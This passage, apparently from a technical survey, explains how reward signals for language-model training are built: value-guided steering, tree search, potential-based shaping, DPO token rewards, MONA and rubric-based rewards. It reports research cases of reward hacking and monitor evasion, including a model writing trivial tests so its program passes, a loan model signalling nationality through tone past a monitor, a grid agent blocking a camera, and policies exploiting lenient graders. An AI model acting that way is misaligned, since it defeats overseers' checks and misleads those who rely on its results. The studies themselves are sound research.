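Suppose the reward model gives every unfinished note a score of 0, and the trainer steers with $\beta = 1$, multiplying each option's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Steering then has no effect on the first word, which is the choice that matters most, and the model still begins with "Your" only 10% of the time. If the trainer uses the true values of 0.33 and 2 instead, the model begins with "Your" 37% of the time, close to the optimal policy's 34%. An exact match would require a *soft value*, which averages exponentiated rewards instead of the rewards themselves.

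To fix this, Rashid and colleagues also train the reward model on beginnings. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length and assume that the preferred response has the better beginning. This is often false for a particular pair, since the losing letter may have the better opening, but it works on average. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings gives the probability that a response with one will beat a response with the other. In the example, a note that begins with "Your" beats one that begins with "I" 83% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.59 between the beginnings' scores, compared with a true gap in value of 1.67.

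Like any value, these scores depend on a policy, because they describe how texts in the preference data tended to continue. A different language model may continue the same beginnings better or worse. Even so, the method did better than earlier steering methods on three text-generation datasets, and about as well as models trained with PPO or DPO. These tests used open-ended text, but they evaluated steering a finished model, not training with a critic.

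### Searching with a value estimate

Steering considers one token at a time. Tree search looks further ahead, as AlphaGo did, and uses value estimates to decide which continuations deserve more attention. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, describe a version in which each action is a whole sentence, which keeps the tree shallow. The search repeats four steps:

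1. Starting from the current text, follow promising sentences down the tree until reaching a text that the search has not yet extended.
2. Have the language model write several possible next sentences.
3. Estimate the value of each longer text with the value network.
4. Update the average value of every earlier text on the path.

After a set number of repetitions, the program adds the best-supported sentence to the response and starts again from there. The value network keeps the computation manageable because the program can estimate the value of a branch without finishing it.

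More search does not always improve accuracy. The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a fine-tuned Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters. With the selection rule from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, accuracy fell from 56.7% at a budget of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 53.6% at 16,000 to 18,000. The larger searches kept returning to a few sentences that had looked good early on.

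Their alternative, ReSCALE, divides the simulation budget into rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each one. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the next, and the best two get four each in the last. With the same language model and value network, ReSCALE reached 58.4% at the largest budget. Bad value estimates alone therefore don't explain the decline, since allocating the simulations differently removed it. Sampling 32 complete answers and keeping the one the value network scored highest gave 53.4%.

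*AlphaZero-like Tree-Search Can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had already applied this kind of search to text scored for human preference as well as to reasoning, and reported that it helped in both. Because a preference task has no correct answer, the search finds the text that the reward model scores highest, much as best-of-$n$ sampling does. A more efficient search will therefore also find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

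## Rewards for parts of a text

An accurate critic gives the opening "I" a value of 0.33, but a trainer shouldn't give the model a reward of 0.33 for writing it, because that value is a prediction of the reward the finished note will bring anyway. If the trainer adds 0.33 for "I" and 2 for "Your" to the final scores of 0, 1 and 2, the totals for notes A, B and C become 0.33, 1.33 and 4, and C's lead over B grows from 1 to 2.67. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy would write C 73% of the time instead of 34%. The mistake is worse for longer texts, because the extra rewards add up at every token.

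Rewarding parts of a text can still speed up learning by giving the model earlier feedback, but it is difficult to do this without changing which responses are best.

### Added rewards that leave the goal unchanged

In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal. Because there was no penalty for riding away from the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

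Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The trainer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives each state a number, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If the cyclist's potential rises as she nears the goal and $\gamma = 1$, she loses exactly as much reward by riding away as she gained by riding closer, so a full loop adds no reward. Ng and his co-authors prove that this *potential-based shaping* never changes the optimal policy. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

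When $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole response, so the total reward changes by the potential of the finished text minus that of the prompt. The prompt's potential is the same for every response, so the ranking of responses does not change as long as all finished texts have the same potential, normally zero.

This condition on finished texts is the only one that matters in language generation. A text only grows, so each state has exactly one history, and a trainer can write any schedule of bonuses as changes in a potential by letting the potential equal the sum of the bonuses given so far. The schedule meets the condition if its bonuses add up to the same total for every response to a prompt. For example, a trainer can add 5 for "Your" and subtract it at the end of the note. Adding 3 for "I" without subtracting it later breaks the condition, because the totals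 become 3, 4 and 2 and the best note is now B instead of C.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the same contrast in robot control, where direct shaping rewards a state's score and potential-based shaping rewards only improvement in that score. A critic's temporal-difference error has the potential-based form, with the estimated value as the potential, so it can guide the policy without double counting.

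Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) say that a good potential is close to the optimal value because it draws exploration towards good states early. A bad one wastes effort but does not change the optimal policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates. The guarantee covers the result of learning, not its speed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the speed depends on the initial estimates and the size of the task's own rewards, and that a simple shift of the potential can improve it.

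### Every language model as a soft Q-function

For each possible next token, a language model computes a number called a *logit*. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, point out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

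Here $Q^*$ is the *soft action value*, which includes the cost of departing from the reference model, and $V^*$ is the *soft value*. Take any language model, multiply its logits by $\beta$ and call the results $Q^*$. Both equations then hold automatically. The reward for each token follows by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V^*(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token added, and $V^*$ is zero once the text is finished. So any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward.

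The result applies even to a network with random weights that writes gibberish. The construction finds a reward to fit whatever the network does, so the existence of that reward is not evidence that the network was trained towards anything or pursues anything. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The reward is also not unique, because adding the same number to every logit in one state changes the reward but not the probabilities. They show that all these rewards differ only by potential-based shaping.

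The result becomes more useful when the reward is known. In the condolence example, the reward arrives only at the end, and the soft value of an unfinished note is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \text{ starting from } s\big]$$

At $\beta = 1$, the soft value is log 2.15, or 0.77, for the prompt, 0.45 after "I" and 2 after "Your". The ordinary values under the reference model were 0.5, 0.33 and 2. The soft values are higher wherever the model still has a choice, because the optimal policy shifts towards the better endings and gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

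### The token rewards in a preference-trained model

The implicit reward that direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives a response is $\beta$ times a log ratio. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token has an implicit reward of its own. Rafailov and colleagues show that for the optimal policy it equals

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

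This is potential-based shaping with the soft value as the potential. The optimal policy opens with "I" 66% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference model. The log ratio, log(0.66/0.90) = −0.31, equals the change in soft value from 0.77 to 0.45, apart from rounding.

| Reply | First word | Rest | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.77 | 0 |
| B | −0.31 | +0.55 | +0.23 | 1 |
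| C | +1.23 | 0 | +1.23 | 2 |

Each sum is the note's reward minus 0.77, the soft value of the prompt. In C, "Your" gets all the credit because only one sentence can follow it.

DPO thus produces a number for every token from judgements of whole responses, with no critic. But the comparisons constrain only the sums of these numbers over whole responses, and a real model is never exactly at the optimum, so experiments are needed to tell whether the numbers pick out the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token rewards singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The result is encouraging but rests on a few examples, and the researchers call for a larger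 study.

They also measured whether searching for more probable text finds better text, as it should if log probabilities under a DPO model encode reward. *Beam search* does this by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With five beams, the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries rose by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. This looks like over-optimisation, and it happened without any further training.

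The same algebra explains why DPO makes even the preferred responses less probable, which had puzzled developers. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's output, must be negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. For the condolence notes, the average is 0.6 × (−0.77) + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 1.23, or −0.27. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these responses are typical of its output, and their probability must fall on average as the policy moves away from the reference model.

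### The claim that pretraining already supplies a reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a model trained only to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its output the *endogenous reward*.

Their argument starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which observes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One standard method chooses action values that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Next-token prediction does the same thing with human text as the record, so a trained model's logits already solve the problem. Working backwards from the logits gives the reward of a complete response:

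$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Because the scale $\alpha$ is constant and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the endogenous reward is higher for responses that are more probable under the model. With $\alpha = 1$, the condolence notes score −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C, apart from the shared constant. The reward therefore ranks the most commonplace note first, which reverses the raters' order of C, B, A.

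The proofs assume that the people who wrote the training text chose words optimally for the true reward, with some randomness, and whether that ranking tracks quality depends on this assumption. It may be roughly right for a collection of expert solutions, but it is a poor description of the web, where spam and insults are also common. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards explain the same behaviour, so no method could recover the true one from text alone. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between responses, and it holds only to the extent that the model matches the optimal writer assumed in the proofs.

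They further prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the upper limit on how far a model falls short of that writer. The limit grows with the square of the response length for the original model and in proportion to the length after training. A tighter upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, however. Without a penalty, the policy that maximises this reward writes the single most probable response every time, which here is A. The researchers note that a second round of training would add nothing, because the policy is already optimal for its own reward.

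The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better response in 70.2% of comparisons on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the study and 64.6% for the best of three other methods that needed no training. The endogenous reward was most accurate on chat, at 84.7%, but did no better than guessing on the hardest comparisons, at 49.4%. Because the model had also been tuned to follow instructions, these results don't show how much pretraining alone contributed.

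The score also depends heavily on the prompt. The same model chose the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with a prompt describing academic preferences, and 30% of the time with one about entertainment. Li and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, and it is, but somebody still has to specify what good text is, by describing it in words instead of comparing texts.

Training on the endogenous reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example the researchers give, the original model drifts into nonsense and stray Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Favouring probable text would stop that kind of rambling whether or not it improved the mathematics. The researchers also warn that a model rewarded for matching its own learned patterns may amplify its errors and biases.

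### Scoring steps, sharing out a score and scoring segments

Other methods score parts of a response more directly. A *process reward model* scores each step, such as a line of a mathematical argument. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023).

The meaning of the scores depends on where the training labels come from. When people mark each step as right or wrong, the labels describe the step itself. When a program estimates the value after each step from rollouts, the labels also depend on the policy, so a sound step gets a low value if the policy is too weak to continue from it. A trainer who uses this second kind of score should reward the change from one step to the next, as with any value estimate.

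Adding up human marks for each step can reward padding. At 0.1 per correct step, forty trivial steps earn 4, while the correct final answer may earn only 1. Using only the lowest step score removes the reward for padding, but the policy can still learn to write steps that merely look right to the scorer. For most prose, it is also unclear what counts as a correct step. Every phrase in note C is grammatical and kind, but the problem is that the memory may not be real.

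*Reward redistribution* divides the reward model's score for a response among its tokens, so it needs no new judgements. The split can follow the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the score. If the weights for B are 0.2 on "I" and 0.8 on the rest, "I" gets 0.2 of B's score of 1 and the rest gets 0.8. Because the shares add up to the original score, a bad split slows learning but doesn't change which response is best.

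Attention weights can easily give a bad split. The network may attend strongly to a word because it lowers the score, yet the word receives a large positive share. The shares also depend on the arbitrary zero of the reward model. If the trainer adds 100 to every score, "I" receives 20.2 in B and 20 in A, although nothing about the notes has changed. DPO's implicit rewards also redistribute the score, minus the soft value of the prompt, but they avoid this problem because the added constant cancels at every token. The beam-search gain of 10 to 15% is therefore some evidence that a shared-out score can be useful, but also a reason not to push it too far.

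*Segment rewards* apply to units larger than a token but smaller than a whole response or conversation, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a turn. People can judge a sentence more sensibly than part of a word, and scoring fewer units produces fewer noisy estimates. But segments that are each acceptable can still make a bad text, especially when an early segment affects how the trainer scores a later one.

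Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with two segments. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a small deduction for length.

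After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to score well on both its tests and its program. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output, and a program that returned the input unchanged. Each test was correct and the program passed them all, but the model's solutions did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Rewarding the tests separately didn't help, because training still credited them for making the later program easy to write.

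### Approval by an overseer who looks ahead

The remedy Farquhar and colleagues propose is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. They call it MONA, for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Instead of the whole return, a MONA agent maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The trainer collects episodes as usual, cuts them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies an ordinary policy update. A step is usually a whole turn or action, since it ends where the environment responds or a reward arrives.

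Approval resembles shaping because both add an estimate of the future to the present reward, but shaping keeps the later rewards and MONA drops them. A bad potential in shaping therefore slows learning, while a bad forecast in MONA changes what the agent learns to do. If the overseer's forecast is the true value under an optimal policy, the agent becomes optimal too. If it is the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In every other case, by design, the agent learns plans only to the extent that the overseer can see why they are useful.

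In the programming task, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. It no longer gained from writing easy tests, so it kept writing varied ones.

A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

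The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 with almost no penalty from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom the biased rule accepted, and doubtfully for an English one, whom it rejected. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its score. The penalty probably didn't teach the ordinary model to hide nationality, since the result was much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

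The protection depends on where the forecasts come from. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing approval by passing each rewrite to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through tone, and nationality again affected the outcome. Approval from a process reward model would have the same weakness if the model's labels came from finished attempts. The overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing what it led to.

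This lowers performance whenever the best plan is one the overseer wouldn't recognise. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they prefer closer monitoring, but propose it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate. MONA also doesn't address faults within a single step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected outputs, or note C, which the model writes in one turn.

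A third experiment measures how much the overseer matters. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then push in two. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original project's released data, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect forecasts, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

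Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with simple classifiers trained on sample episodes. His best agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might raise the success rate or bring the cheating back. He also ran most configurations only once.

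## Written criteria, reference texts and model confidence as rewards

A reward model learns its standard from raters' choices, and nobody can read that standard from the trained network. A trainer who wants an explicit standard can write criteria and have a language model check each response against them. She can also compare responses with an example of a good one, or use no outside standard and reward the model for agreeing with itself. These signals differ most in where their information about quality comes from.

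### From a constitution to a rubric for each prompt

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced part of the human judgement in RLHF with a short list of written principles. A language model read two responses to a prompt and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a preference model on these choices, as it would have on human ones, and then ran reinforcement learning. The team used no human labels for harmfulness and could change the objective without collecting new ones. Anyone could read the principles. The team also wanted a less evasive assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests.

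The developers supplied the principles, and the judging model used what it had learned from human text to interpret them in each case. Given a principle against claims the writer can't know to be true, such a model would probably reject condolence note C.

A list that has to cover every prompt is necessarily general. "Be harmless" doesn't help anyone choose between two accounts of a drug's side effects, so later developers wrote a *rubric* for each prompt, a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds it in the response and 0 if not:

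$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the rubric for the condolence note gives +5 for expressing sympathy, +3 for offering support and −2 for a claim about the father that the writer can't know. Note A ("I am sorry for your loss") expresses sympathy, doesn't offer support and makes no such claim, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Note B offers support but doesn't explicitly express sympathy, and scores 0.5. Note C scores 0. The raters ranked the notes in the reverse order.

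A lenient grader might count an expression of sympathy as an implicit offer of support. Note A would then score 1.0, the same as a longer note that offers support explicitly, so the reward would not train the model to make the offer.

The formula also lets merits offset faults. A note that combines all three sentences earns 5 + 3 out of 10, or 0.8, and beats the honest note A. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking some criteria as essential and setting the whole reward to zero when a response fails one. If the ban on invention is essential, the combined note scores 0. A rubric can therefore make a criterion mandatory, which a single score from a reward model cannot do.

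Yu and colleagues train models that answer questions about images, and many of their criteria have definite answers, such as the time on a clock. For these criteria, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the right one. The language model isn't shown the right value, so it can't copy that by mistake. Their method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly have checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about prose.

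Splitting a judgement into criteria also reduces noise. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, point out that a single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, or 1/40 for ten criteria. The drawback is that averaging gives partial credit. If a user wants three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that meets two of these demands earns 2/3, though the user wanted all three. Training on such checklists raised a model's score by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can mark. But averaging reduces only independent errors, so it does not correct for a grader that is too lenient on every criterion.

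### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured what happens when a policy trains against such a grader. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. The four runs differed only in subject and grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is common in practice because it is cheap, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.

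For reference, the researchers used a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses but never supplied a training reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training grader now credited and had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

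$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $N$ is 1 for a new credit and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose training wins new credit for two criteria, one of weight 5 that the panel accepts and one of weight 3 that it rejects. The rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
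| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | Peaked at 0.293, ended at 0.277 | Peaked at 0.319, ended at 0.316 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged that the policy's answers failed almost two thirds of the criteria they were newly credited with meeting, yet the training reward kept rising. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

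The rise is better evidence than the level, but random grading errors also produce new false credits, which make up a growing share of the total once real improvement slows. As a separate check, the policy trained against the weak grader also got worse after step 200 on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians. Some of the 15–21% under the strong grader may be the panel's own mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' pass or fail labels, the strong training grader did about as well as the panel's members.

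The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. The grader gave credit when the response met only part of a compound criterion (36%), only implied the required content (35%), or gave a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader of the same kind seems to make the same types of mistakes less often.

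A trainer who can't use the panel can decide when to stop training by measuring the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as training succeeds, because the policy becomes more likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

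In the same test, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel when shown the medical rubric, while the policy trained against the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without it. The model could already meet most of the rubrics' criteria, and its main difficulty was guessing what they were.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

The study's second finding is more worrying because it concerns the strong grader. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained against that grader with the starting model's. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it.

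The panel, judging without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance, 2.91 lower on conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics help to explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of those on errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be wrong or bloated. Longer answers contained more false claims mostly because they contained more claims,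 and the proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many presence criteria an answer met.

How serious this disagreement is depends on the judges' instructions. Their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The judges without a rubric therefore had a standard that the training rubrics had mostly left out. The disagreement was much milder on HealthBench prompts, where the starting model won only 57% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner. This may be partly because physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content, but the study shows only a correlation and ran each configuration once.

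A better grader helps but can't fully solve the problem. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one cut the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the best of the four runs, judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

### Planting a known fault in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) planted one bias at a time. Their reward was an ordinary grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of the response itself, or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B on all eight combinations of these four features with two datasets,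 one of instructions and one of health questions.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never learned to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because it rarely did either by chance, which left training little to reinforce.

On the instruction data, the rewarded words caught on at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues relate this order to how often each feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps. The odds of finding the rewarded words were slightly higher in successful responses than in failures (an odds ratio of 1.09), whereas the odds of finding self-praise were about half as high (0.53). A bias that overlaps with quality spreads early because training reinforces both together, and the overlap also makes the bias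 harder to notice. However, six cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

Training with no planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the scores of some damaged models barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that its judge has some of the planted biases. The bonus was large, equal to the ordinary score a response needed to count as a success, so the subtler biases of a real grader may take longer to find.

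### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy learns to exploit a fixed rubric, the trainer can keep changing it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, with Scale AI, August 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. GRPO compares the responses in a group with one another, so they are all graded on the same reduced rubric. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method requires no extra grading.

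The method leaves the average direction of training almost unchanged. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and its group's average, so that the response's advantage before scaling is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

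Two responses can have the same full advantage of 10 when one gets it all from a single criterion and the other gains 1 on each of ten. At $f = 0.5$ both average 5, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first response and 1.6 for the second. The model should therefore learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than a general improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

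They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked quality on benchmarks outside the training data with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

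| Benchmark | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The largest medical gain was 3 points, with a 4-billion-parameter model. Dropout mainly slows the later decline. With dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. A trainer who used occasional checks by a better grader to stop at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

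Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and the trainer drops each criterion independently with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further at every model size.

Dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) works on that earlier stage and repairs defects in a rubric before training starts.

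### Comparing a response with a reference text

A trainer who has a good reference answer to the prompt can reward responses for resembling it. Exact matching works for a numerical answer such as 444, but for a written letter, she has to choose which features of the reference matter.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, split them into content and style. Their method is called RLVRR. For content, a language model lists the points an answer should make and picks out a few short keywords for each from the reference, about 15% of its text in all. During training, a program finds the keywords in the response and scores each point by the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts:

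$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of longest common sequence for point } m}{\text{length of the longer keyword list for point } m}$$

To score style, the language model writes small programs in advance that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the content and style scores. No model grades outputs during training, so the reward takes almost no compute to calculate.

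Suppose the reference for the condolence note is "I am sorry for your loss. I am here whenever you want to talk." Its points are sympathy, with the keywords "sorry" and "loss", and support, with "here" and "talk". Notes A and B each make one point in full and score 0.5, and C scores 0. Repetition doesn't help, because a response with "sorry" twice has a longer keyword list and scores 2/3 on that point. But "My heart goes out to you" scores 0, and "I am not sorry for your loss, and I am not here to talk" scores 1. A model that starts out writing sensible notes is unlikely to produce that last sentence. Jiang and colleagues soften the penalty for different wording by using three references and taking the best match for each point, but the reward still measures vocabulary rather than meaning.

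Other methods use the model's own probabilities. As Jiang and colleagues describe them, RLPR and VeriFree reward the policy according to how probable it finds the reference answer. In a reasoning task, the policy first writes its reasoning $z$, and the reward is then

$$r(z) = \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, z)$$

or an average over the tokens of the answer. Reasoning that makes the known answer look likely earns more. Nobody has to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent, which is hard to program outside mathematics.

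Earlier tests of this idea used answers of about ten words. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35, but a 300-token letter has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but most tokens in a letter follow from grammar, regardless of what the writer was thinking. And when many different letters would be acceptable, a plan for a good one earns little reward if the reference is a different letter.

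Jiang and colleagues compared several signals on the same 10,000 prompts, starting from Qwen2.5 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The scores are averages over five tests of open-ended instruction following.

| Training signal | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Overlap of word sequences with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
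| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric, graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR ranked first. Its lead over plain imitation of ten times as many references is small, though Jiang and colleagues call it a substantial improvement. They also ran the rival methods themselves, and the average combines scores on a ten-point scale with percentages.

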